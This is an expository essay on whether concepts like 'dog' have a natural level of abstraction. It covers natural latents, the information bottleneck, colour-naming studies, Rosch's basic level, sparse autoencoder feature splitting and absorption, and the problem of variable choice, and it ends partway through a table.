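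Wentworth's allowance for repeated encounters handles Tib but not dust, which covers more of the barn than either the cat or the cheese does and which the mouse meets constantly. To rank dust below cats, the rule has to include how much each thing matters to the mouse, and it then depends on the same purposes that the listener didn't know.

The simple version is still a sensible guess about a complete stranger, but it consistently favours the broadest word, because animals occupy more of the world than dogs do, and dogs more than terriers. People who see a terrier usually say "dog" rather than "animal".

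### Putting a purpose into the mathematics

The information bottleneck is a way to choose a summary for a stated purpose. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) developed it in *The information bottleneck method* because earlier theories of compression required someone to decide in advance which errors mattered. Their main example is a recording of speech. A good summary for writing down the words leaves out most of what makes the voice distinctive, while a good summary for identifying the speaker keeps the voice and can leave out most of the words.

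Let $X$ be the data, $Y$ the target that someone wants to know about, and $T$ a summary made from $X$ alone. The best summary minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the amount of detail the summary keeps, and $I(T;Y)$ is how much it reveals about the target. The number $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two. Somebody with $\beta = 5$ will accept up to five bits of detail for each bit about the target, so each bit of detail must add at least $1/\beta$, or 0.2 bits, of information about the target.

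If $\beta$ is 1 or less, a constant is always among the best summaries, because $T$ can't contain more information about $Y$ than about the data $T$ came from. As $\beta$ rises, the best summary becomes more detailed.

In the building with four sensors, let $X$ be the readings from the first room and $Y$ the readings from the second. The best summary is then the heating bit $G$. If $X$ is just $X_{11}$ and $Y$ is $X_{12}$, it is $(G, A_1)$, the heating and the first room's light. These are the natural latents for the same divisions, and this holds for any exact natural latent $\Lambda$ over two blocks. Anything computed from the first block can reveal the second only through $\Lambda$, so $I(T;Y) = I(T;\Lambda)$. Keeping this information requires at least as many bits of detail, so

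$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y) \ \ge\ (1-\beta)\, I(T;\Lambda).$$

When $\beta$ is above 1, the right-hand side is smallest when $T$ contains all of $\Lambda$, and $T = \Lambda$ reaches this minimum. Choosing a division therefore amounts to choosing a target. Once somebody has chosen the target, the exact value of $\beta$ doesn't matter as long as it is above 1.

The value of $\beta$ matters when the target includes things that someone may or may not need. Let $X$ now be all four sensors, and let $Y$ be the answers to whatever questions come up during the day. Suppose the chance of needing a particular bit is $p$, regardless of the state of the building. Including that bit in the summary adds 1 to $I(X;T)$ and $p$ to $I(T;Y)$, which changes the total by $1 - \beta p$. The best summary therefore includes a bit exactly when $p > 1/\beta$.

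| User | Chance of needing $G$, $A_1$, $A_2$ | Kept at a price of 0.4 | Kept at 0.2 | Kept at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works mostly in the first room | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | $G$ | $(G, A_1)$ | $(G, A_1, A_2)$ |
| Works mostly in the second room | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | $G$ | $(G, A_2)$ | $(G, A_1, A_2)$ |
| Electrician checking the lights | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | $(A_1, A_2)$ | $(A_1, A_2)$ | $(A_1, A_2)$ |

Changing the price moves the first two users up or down the diamond of natural latents. Which side they are on depends on their interests, and no measure of granularity could determine it.

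The electrician's summary isn't in the diamond, because every sensor reports the heating and so every natural latent over these sensors includes it. The summary is still a function of something in the common stock, since one can compute it from $(G, A_1, A_2)$. But a technician who wants to know about the noise in one sensor needs a bit that no natural latent contains.

The calculation also bears on Wentworth's point about goals that become clear only later. Suppose somebody might need any of 1,000 independent bits, each with a 1 per cent chance. The best summary contains none of them if the penalty for including a bit is 0.05, and all of them if it is 0.005. An uncertain goal is therefore a reason to keep every bit only if the penalty is low. If the sensors will still be available later, it may be better to wait and read them once the goal is clear.

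### How languages divide up colours

Colour words are a good test of this trade-off, because people with much the same eyesight divide up colours quite differently. Some languages have a single word for green and blue. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) argued in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* that languages come close to the best possible balance between simplicity and accuracy, and that small changes in $\beta$ explain much of the variation between them.

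The same team's companion paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), describes the test in detail. The test uses a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named 330 coloured chips, along with similar data for American English. In the model, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener tries to reconstruct the colour. Complexity is how much information the word contains about the speaker's meaning. Accuracy depends on how closely the listener's idea of the colour matches the speaker's.

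For each language, the researchers found the value of $\beta$ at which its colour words came closest to the theoretical limit, and compared those words with the best artificial system for that value. They tested the model on languages they had left out when estimating how often speakers need each colour.

| Model | Average shortfall from the limit | Average difference from the matching artificial system |
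|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rival model that measures complexity by the number of common colour terms | 0.70 | 0.47 |

As $\beta$ rises, the artificial systems stay the same for a while and then suddenly gain a new category. A small change in how much speakers value accuracy can therefore move a language from one set of colour words to another. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated the main result and found that real languages cluster near the simple end of the range.

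The study gives only indirect evidence about purposes. The researchers assumed that the need to mention each colour is the same in every language, and they estimated that need from how people name colours. All the differences between languages then had to come from $\beta$, which they fitted to each language and didn't measure independently. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues look at need more directly in *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need*. Languages tend to name warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and the objects people talk about tend to have warm colours.

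Changes within a language also suggest that purposes affect the level a concept refers to. In 1978 Nafaanra, a language of Ghana, had one term for green, blue and dark colours. It now has separate words for green and blue. *Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages* attributes changes like this to a growing need for finer distinctions. The change in vocabulary is well documented, but the growing need is inferred from it.

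Efficiency alone doesn't explain why languages have the colour words they do. When researchers randomly generated colour categories as smooth clusters, the resulting systems were often closer to the theoretical limit of efficiency than real languages are, even though some looked quite unlike human systems. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) used neural networks that learned words from earlier networks and also communicated with them. The networks produced systems that were both efficient and similar to human ones. Learning alone and communication alone did not produce such systems as clearly.

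Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that networks playing a colour-discrimination game reached a similar balance to human languages, but only when they had to use separate symbols, like words. Language models can also reorganize random colour vocabularies into efficient ones as they pass them on. In Imel and Zaslavsky's *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of balances found in human languages, while the other models tested ended up with simple systems.

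The approach also works for some categories of objects. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, studied Dutch and French names for 192 household containers. The naming systems fell short of the limit by 0.16 to 0.18, compared with about 0.3 for artificial systems that applied the same names to shuffled containers. The best value of $\beta$ was about 1.2, which suggests that speakers put only slightly more weight on accuracy than on simplicity.

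For animals, the researchers compared the model with a proposed order, based on 144 languages, in which languages gain broad terms. Words for fish, birds and snakes come before words for mammals and for small creatures such as worms and insects. As $\beta$ rises, the model's categories split in a way that partly matches this order, though critics have questioned the accuracy of the language data.

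This explains how a whole vocabulary can become finer, but English has "animal", "dog" and "terrier" all at once. A single value of $\beta$ gives one set of categories, so it doesn't explain why a person who knows all three words usually chooses "dog".

### Why people say "dog"

In 1976, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called this middle level the basic level. They asked people to list the attributes of categories such as furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. People listed few attributes for furniture, many more for chairs, and hardly any further ones for kitchen chairs. The basic level is therefore the level below which narrower categories add few attributes. People also used basic-level names most often for pictures, and were quickest to confirm that a picture belonged to a basic-level category.

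For Rosch's American participants, the basic level was "tree" and "fish", rather than "maple" and "trout" as anthropologists' studies of how people classify plants and animals had suggested. People who depend on particular plants and animals may notice differences between them that most city dwellers don't.

Category utility, a measure that Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed in 1985, turns Rosch's explanation into a formula. It combines how often a category applies with how much it helps someone guess a thing's features:

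$$CU(c) = P(c) \sum_f \left[ P(f \mid c)^2 - P(f)^2 \right].$$

The squares come from a simple model of guessing. If a fraction $p$ of things have a feature, and someone guesses that it is present a fraction $p$ of the time, then they correctly guess that it is present with probability $p^2$. A narrower category tells you more about the features of its members but applies to fewer things.

Suppose half the things a newcomer meets are animals, half of those animals are dogs, and a fifth of those dogs are terriers. The newcomer knows two features that all animals have, eight more that all dogs have, and two more that all terriers have. Only members of a category have its features. The same is true for a breeder, except that four-fifths of the animals the breeder meets are dogs, three-quarters of those dogs are terriers, and the breeder knows ten special features of terriers instead of two.

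| Category | Newcomer | Newcomer with the breeder's knowledge | Newcomer who meets as many terriers as the breeder | Breeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Dog | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Terrier | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

"Dog" is clearly best for the newcomer. Neither extra knowledge nor extra meetings change this on their own, but together they make "terrier" as good as "dog".

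Real experts show much the same pattern. In 1991, James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor tested dog experts and bird experts on both dogs and birds. The experts showed the usual preference for the basic level when tested outside their own field. In their own field, they listed about as many new features for the narrower categories as for the basic ones and recognized both about equally quickly, so expertise had made a second level available without removing the first.

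Category utility only partly explains what people mean. Someone has to decide which features to count, and a breeder, a vet and a postman would probably list different ones. People may also value details that a measure of efficiency would discard. According to *From Tokens to Thoughts*, human categories preserve nuances of context that language models compress away.

The preferred level is also only a default. A newcomer pointing out one animal at a dog show has to say "the terrier", because "the dog" could mean any of them. Someone counting the passengers and animals on a ferry may call the same terrier an animal. A listener who knows how familiar the speaker is with dogs can predict their usual word, but also needs to know the purpose of the remark to predict the level they will use on a particular occasion.

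## What do trained neural networks show about concepts at several levels?

A trained neural network is a real example of a detailed model like Bob's, which has 10²⁵ molecules and no variable labelled "temperature". A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations, none of which is labelled "dog", "terrier" or "animal". To find out whether the network uses such a concept, researchers have to look for it in the activations, and in doing so they have run into the problem of levels.

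### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

One popular tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list. For activations $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of one feature, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is itself a list of numbers. Multiplying the directions by their strengths and adding them up gives $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. Training minimizes

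$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f(x)),$$

where $S$ is larger when more features are active, or more strongly active. The researcher chooses how many features the list contains. (Researchers often call the features "latents", but nothing in the training requires them to be natural latents.)

When researchers lengthen the list, a broad feature is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an early example with base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

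The penalty on active features explains much of this. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for punctuation marks and another for what is special about commas. Every comma then needs two active features. If the comma feature's direction also includes what all punctuation marks share, one is enough. In the information desk analogy, the autoencoder's penalty depends roughly on the number of notebooks fetched, while condensation measures the amount of text. Copying the general facts into every specialized notebook lowers the autoencoder's penalty because fewer notebooks are fetched, but the repeated text is wasteful by condensation's measure.

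### Holes in a general feature

Splitting a concept into narrower features can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Researchers can combine the two to get "starts with L", and for some purposes the separate features are more useful.

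Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome pattern called feature absorption, in which a specific feature is active in place of a general one that also applies. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, had a feature that was active on most words starting with S. It was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When they switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

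Chanin and colleagues showed why this happens using artificial data built from four features, one present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only together with the first, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The autoencoder now used its first feature only when the second was absent, and its second feature combined the directions of both. This reduced the average number of active features for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 without making its copy of the data less accurate.

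Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had published. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those with fewer active features. Changing an autoencoder's size can therefore produce features that are neither broader nor narrower versions of a concept anyone uses, such as "starts with S, but isn't *short*". A feature for deception with similar gaps would miss some cases of deception.

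### Is there a right number of features?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

To test completeness, they compared eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and measured how the error changed. The error fell if a feature added something new and rose if the smaller autoencoder already represented much the same information. New features tended to have directions unlike any in the smaller autoencoder. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was for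 the phrase "make sure", and when it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features can be broken into simpler ones by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder expressed each direction as a sum of, on average, about four simpler directions. The parts of the "Einstein" feature included science, famous people, astronomy and Germany. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time.

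Leask and colleagues conclude that small autoencoders miss some features, large ones combine features, and no single size gives a complete list of atomic features. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Their evidence that small autoencoders are incomplete is strong, at least for the two language models they studied. The Einstein result is weaker evidence that "Einstein" is the wrong unit, because the basic directions explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the original ones. The rest may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Also, if a concept includes the more general concepts above it, as "fir" includes the facts about trees, "Einstein" should contain "scientist" even if it is the right unit.

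Large autoencoders can also combine independent things. For example, one sensor in the four-sensor building, without its noise, depends only on the heating and the room's light, which are each on half the time. An autoencoder with one feature for each has an average of one feature active. A second autoencoder, with three features for "only the heating is on", "only the light is on" and "both are on", has an average of 0.75 active and copies the reading just as accurately. It has no single feature that is active whenever the heating is on, although the heating is the natural latent between the two rooms. One can still work out from its features whether the heating is on.

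Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to keep broad and narrow features together. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to copy the activations several times, using progressively more of its list. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the copy made from the first $m$ features alone, the main part of the training loss is

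$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2.$$

For Gemma-2-2B, $\mathcal{M}$ contained five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the input reasonably well without the rest, so a general feature among them has to activate even in cases that a more specific feature later in the list covers. The table compares this autoencoder with a standard one, each with an average of 40 active features per token (a word or piece of a word).

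| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of absorption in the first-letter test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka autoencoder kept general features largely intact alongside specific ones, with only a small loss of accuracy. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, it learned a feature for female words and names as well as separate features for "Lily" and "Sue". A standard autoencoder with 300 features included those two names in its general feature, but one with 1,000 features left them out. So researchers don't have to choose between levels, and much of the damage to general features came from the training method rather than the network.

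Bussmann and colleagues chose the five sizes, so the result doesn't show that there are five levels. Training also averages the error over a body of text, so which features are among the first 2,048 presumably depends on what that text is about. A feature for terriers would be more likely to be included if the text came from dog-breeding manuals than if it came from news stories. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run or at every level of sparsity, and the agreement theorem for perfect condensations has no counterpart for this method.

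### Many explanations of one network

Seeing which concepts are needed to explain how the network computes its answers could help settle which level a human concept refers to, but only if there is just one such explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and found 85. On average, they could label each circuit's neurons with logical steps in about 536 consistent ways. They then started with two possible algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

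The problem was worse in larger networks. Of the many networks trained, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match of the second type, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after about four functions.

Some of this variety is harmless. Two groups of neurons may contain the same information, just as you can measure the temperature from either of two pockets of air. But different algorithms can use different concepts. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check whether at least one input is true and whether both are. Another is to check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is. The answers to the first pair of questions don't tell you which input is true when only one is, and the answers to the second pair don't distinguish "both" from "neither". Neither pair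 determines the other, so they are not equivalent latents or even nested ones. Méloux and colleagues kept the type of explanation fixed, so this conflict arises even before anyone chooses between levels.

They left open whether larger networks have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides some evidence from real language models. The interpretability company Goodfire had earlier removed 18 neurons from a large model, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step (the equivalent of "Simba"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

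| Model | Questions tested | Changed by all 12 neurons | Changed by two subsets with no neuron in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer, so the chosen ones did matter. But for most of the questions in two of the three models, no single group was essential. (A "change" here means that the model came to prefer the first token of the other answer. Yavuz didn't check the separate subsets by having the model write out its answers.)

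In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting a group of 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the 12 neurons their values from a question about a different capital also had almost no effect. The model depended on a signal from these neurons that was nearly the same for every question. Without the second test, the first result could easily be misread as evidence that the neurons hold facts about capitals.

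### When every match fits

When Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they used a test based on causal abstraction. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm would record whether the giver is the first or second person named, and answer with the other name. To test for this algorithm, a researcher looks for a part of the activations that seems to store the record, and replaces that part with its value from a sentence where the giver is named in the other position. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a good match for the network.

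The record may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first trains a map that rearranges the activations to gather the record in one place. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under some fairly mild assumptions. The most important is that the activations never lose information about the input. A complicated enough map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's record itself, and produce activations that lead to the required answer.

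Their experiments used flexible maps to match the algorithm about names to language models that had failed to learn the task, and to match it perfectly to untrained models with random weights. If an untrained network matches as well as a trained one, a match is no evidence that training gave the network the concept. A match also can't show which level the network uses, since an algorithm that relies on "fir" and one that relies on "tree" could both match. Similarly, a map that finds "good" might just as easily find "seems good to people".

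*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) names the general problem after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent signs of social perception. Sparse autoencoders and causal tests have likewise produced plausible explanations of random networks. The remedy is to compare each explanation with serious alternatives.

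Restricting the map also helps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map, which can only add up multiples of the activations, came close to a perfect match only after full training, so a linear match is real evidence. But the restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. In the gas, for example, temperature depends on the squares of the molecules' velocities, so no linear map from positions and velocities would find it. Researchers who allow more complicated maps can find more concepts, but each match is then weaker evidence. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two. Lewis's preference for referents with short definitions raises a similar difficulty, because it too depends on which language counts as simple.

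### Are neurons the right size?

In late 2026, several researchers argued for going back to the network's own neurons. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, says researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons for lack of room. In an early image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. With a better architecture but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. For language models, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts neurons by whether they have one role, mostly one or several.

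If this is right, researchers no longer have to choose an arbitrary length for a feature list, because the network has its own units. But those units needn't be the same size as human concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that contributes the name "John" both when a model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. "John" is broader than either fact, and neither fact has a neuron of its own. They found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. But making the model get a fact wrong usually means changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact.

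The number of neurons needed also depends on the model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A concept that takes one neuron in a small model may therefore take several in a large one. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely, and that some of its newer work describes models' thinking "at different levels of abstraction".

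### Testing features as natural latents

Autoencoders are trained for accuracy and sparsity, not for mediation or redundancy. An autoencoder reconstructs one list of activations at a time, without dividing it into blocks. If it were trained on the readings of one sensor in the building, it would gain as much accuracy from representing the sensor's private noise as from representing the heating, because each accounts for one bit of the reading. A natural latent would leave the noise out. Splitting and absorption show what happens to general concepts under a sparsity penalty, so they are only indirect evidence about natural latents.

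A direct test would need text divided into blocks, such as the two halves of a long document. A feature for French text would probably pass the redundancy test, since either half is enough to identify the language. A feature for the word "short" would often fail, because the word may appear in only one half. The French feature alone wouldn't mediate between the halves, because they also share a subject and an author, but a group of features might. If the two halves have a natural latent, the uniqueness theorem implies that it determines every feature that passes the redundancy test.

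The researcher would still have to choose the blocks. Two neighbouring sentences in a French novel may describe the same storm, while two distant chapters may share little more than the language, the characters and the author's style. A feature for storms could pass the redundancy test if the blocks are sentences but fail it if they are chapters.

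## Does choosing a level bring back the ambiguity that uniqueness was meant to remove?

The uniqueness theorem applies only to latents over the same division, so two researchers who divide the same novel differently can find different natural latents. How much two people's latents can differ depends on what they already share.

| What they share | How far apart their latents can be |
|---|---|
| The division, with both conditions met exactly | 0 bits |
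| The division, with both conditions met approximately | Limited by the size of the errors |
| Only the system | No general limit |

The middle row covers differences of precision. Suppose two people sort the fraction of heads in Carol's first batch of flips into bins a tenth wide, but one starts the bins half a bin later. Knowing one person's bin then leaves about 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The bins could start anywhere, so there are many such latents, but by the theorem any two differ by at most about 2 bits. No such bound applies to the last row. For a tank of gas, the natural latent over separate pockets and the natural latent over two perfect snapshots a second apart differ by at least about 10²⁵ bits.

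### Counting the candidates

Candidates can differ greatly even when there are few of them. The building with four sensors has seven independent bits, so it has 128 possible states. There are $2^{127} - 1$ ways to sort these states into two classes, so specifying one takes about 127 bits. Allowing more classes gives far more ways. But the seven ways of dividing the sensors into two blocks give only four natural latents, so two bits are enough to specify which one is meant.

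Ignoring some of the sensors doesn't add any latents. There are 25 ways to choose two separate blocks from four sensors if some can be left out. Nine give the heating alone, seven add the first room's light, seven add the second room's, and two give the heating and both lights.

Wentworth gives roughly this answer to people who worry that choosing a level brings the ambiguity back. He accepts that different minds won't all use the same concepts, but he thinks they choose from a discrete set determined by the environment, like books on a shelf, rather than from a continuum. In the building example, there are four concepts to choose from.

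Other systems have many more natural latents. Suppose each pair among 20 people shares a one-bit secret that nobody else knows. If we divide the people into two groups, the natural latent consists of the secrets shared across the groups. A different division always gives a different set of secrets, so there are $2^{19} - 1$, or 524,287, natural latents. This is the kind of overlap that Adragna worried about with subsets of dogs. Nineteen bits are still enough to pick one latent, and the number of latents is tiny compared with the number of ways to sort the system's $2^{190}$ states, but nobody could learn a separate word for each latent.

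The shelf comparison also fails when the latents change gradually from one to the next. In the random walk of 1,000 coin tosses, the position at any cut mediates exactly between the parts before and after it. The earlier part determines that position, and the later part leaves about one bit of uncertainty about it, because the next position is one step above or below. That gives 999 approximate natural latents, each nearly the same as its neighbours. A listener who is off by one toss loses little, but the series has no gap where one concept could end and the next begin.

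Critics of Wentworth's theory raised a similar doubt about distance. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before it could reach another galaxy. Most useful concepts likewise matter only over limited distances. The critics asked whether such concepts fall into clearly separate levels or form a continuum, and theorems about very large distances don't answer this.

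### Is "what dogs share" circular?

The count for the building started with a list of sensors. For "dog", the blocks are batches of dogs, and it seems someone must already know which animals are dogs to form them. If so, the theory can't explain where the concept comes from.

*When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* argues that circular definitions are often harmless. The equations $x = y - 1$ and $y = x/2$ define each number in terms of the other, but together they have exactly one solution, $x = -2$ and $y = -1$. Circular definitions are a problem when the second only repeats the first. A landlord who defines a big dog as one that isn't small, and a small dog as one that isn't big, has told the tenant nothing about which dogs are allowed.

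Sorting things into clusters is circular, but harmlessly so. An animal's cluster depends on what the clusters are like, which depends on which animals are in them. A computer can start with a guess, then correct the groupings and the cluster descriptions in turn until neither changes.

Suppose six animals have shoulder heights of 24 and 26 cm (two cats), 56 and 58 cm (two collies), and 80 and 82 cm (two Great Danes). They must be split into two clusters so that each animal's height is closer to its own cluster's average than to the other's. Only two of the 31 possible splits meet this condition. One separates the cats from the dogs, and the other separates the Great Danes from the cats and collies.

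So the circularity rules out some answers but can leave more than one. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* accepts this, arguing that a few possible answers are often fine and only a continuum of them is a serious problem. One can also break the tie by adding up each point's squared distance from its cluster's average. The total is 582 for cats against dogs and 1,030 for Great Danes against the rest, so the first split fits better.

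However, that measure can't determine the level. The total falls to 6 with three clusters, one each for cats, collies and Great Danes, and to zero with six clusters of one animal each. Adding clusters never makes the fit worse, so someone has to decide how many to allow.

One popular remedy is to choose the number of clusters that gives the most stable clustering when the data are resampled or slightly altered. *On the Reliability of Clustering Stability in the Large Sample Regime* describes a problem with this method: clusterings usually become more stable as the sample grows. With thousands of animals, the split into two clusters and the split into three could both be very stable, and stability would then help little in deciding whether "dog" or "collie" is the right level.

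### The choice of axes

Someone also chose to sort the six animals by height alone. Sorting them by bark or genome would group the collies with the Great Danes and separate them from the cats. Wentworth and Lorell regard this agreement between features as the mark of a real category. People can recognize a dog from its face, fur, bark or DNA, so a clustering that uses a wide variety of features should find dogs regardless of which features it includes.

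A reader objected that this only moves the circularity elsewhere. The reader argued that one could measure endless features, and that people know to consider barks and fur because they already know what dogs are like. Wentworth replied that choosing features is a separate problem from circularity, and that he expects robustness to solve it.

Robustness helps with "dog" because so many unrelated features agree, but it helps less where features conflict. Dolphins group with fish by body shape and habitat, and with other mammals by lungs, milk and ancestry. Both groupings are real, and each rests on many features. Adding more features doesn't settle which is better, because the result depends on how many of each sort one adds.

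Robustness also favours some levels without ruling out the rest. Many features separate dogs from cats, but many also separate mammals from birds, and quite a few separate poodles from greyhounds. Categories at all three levels could pass any reasonable test of agreement between features.

### Has the problem moved to the observables?

Wentworth proposes that a learner finds features the same way it finds concepts, by looking for summaries that make different parts of the raw data independent. The learner starts with data such as camera pixels, which nobody had to choose with dogs in mind. It finds simple features in the pixels, then looks for further summaries that make those features independent.

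The building example shows how much depends on this starting point. Each sensor reports three bits, so we could also treat the 12 reported bits as separate observables. There are 2,047 ways to divide 12 observables into two blocks, but these give only eight natural latents, one for each combination of the heating and the two lights, including none of them. The new latents include the electrician's summary, which covers the two lights but not the heating. Choosing a latent now takes three bits instead of two.

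But if anything computable from the building's state can count as an observable, all the candidates that the theory had eliminated qualify again. For any of the $2^{127} - 1$ ways of sorting the states into two classes, there could be two instruments that each report the class. Either report determines the class, and the class determines both reports, so the class is an exact natural latent over them.

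Ordinary descriptions can disagree too, so the problem isn't limited to the two instruments, which may seem contrived. Suppose two particles lie on a line, 2 cm apart. Their midpoint is 10 cm to the left or right of a mark, and either particle may be the one further left, with all four arrangements equally likely.

| Blocks | Natural latent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The position of each particle | The whole arrangement | 2 |
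| The midpoint, and the separation with its direction | A constant | 0 |

A particle 9 cm to the right of the mark must have its partner at 11 cm, so you can work out the whole arrangement from either position. You can't tell from the midpoint which particle is on the left. Physicists use both descriptions, and anyone can convert one into the other. Critics of Wentworth's theory used a similar pair of particles to argue that its results depend on an unexplained choice of variables.

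Wentworth replied that there is a strongly preferred way to divide the universe into variables, because causes act locally. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that each mix together five distant patches of space, and that an agent's senses don't deliver data in that form. One can still redescribe the contents of a single patch, but this doesn't change what the patch shares with others. The critics weren't fully persuaded. They noted that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable by any ordinary standard, even though it combines particles that may be far apart. They also pointed out that many small local changes of description, applied in turn to overlapping patches, can add up to one that isn't local.

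Locality is a good reason to reject the two instruments. It is a better reason than the complaint that their reports are unnatural, which would need support from something like Lewis's eligibility. But locality doesn't fix the size of the patches, and the levels of a gas, a forest or a novel all depend on that size. Philosophers of science call this general difficulty the problem of variable choice. According to *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, James Woodward argued in 2016 that the problem goes beyond the older question of which properties are natural kinds. The data and modelling methods available to scientists also limit their choice of variables.

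One could try to avoid choosing a division. Wentworth suggested requiring that most random samples of, say, 2 per cent of a dog's atoms be enough to recognize the dog. The simplest version fails, because one can encode a message so that any 2 per cent of the pieces reveal it and any smaller share reveals nothing. Even a working version would require choosing a percentage, and that choice affects the result in the sensor example.

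| Sensors in the sample | Samples that reveal the heating | Samples that reveal the first room's light | Samples that reveal the heating and both lights |
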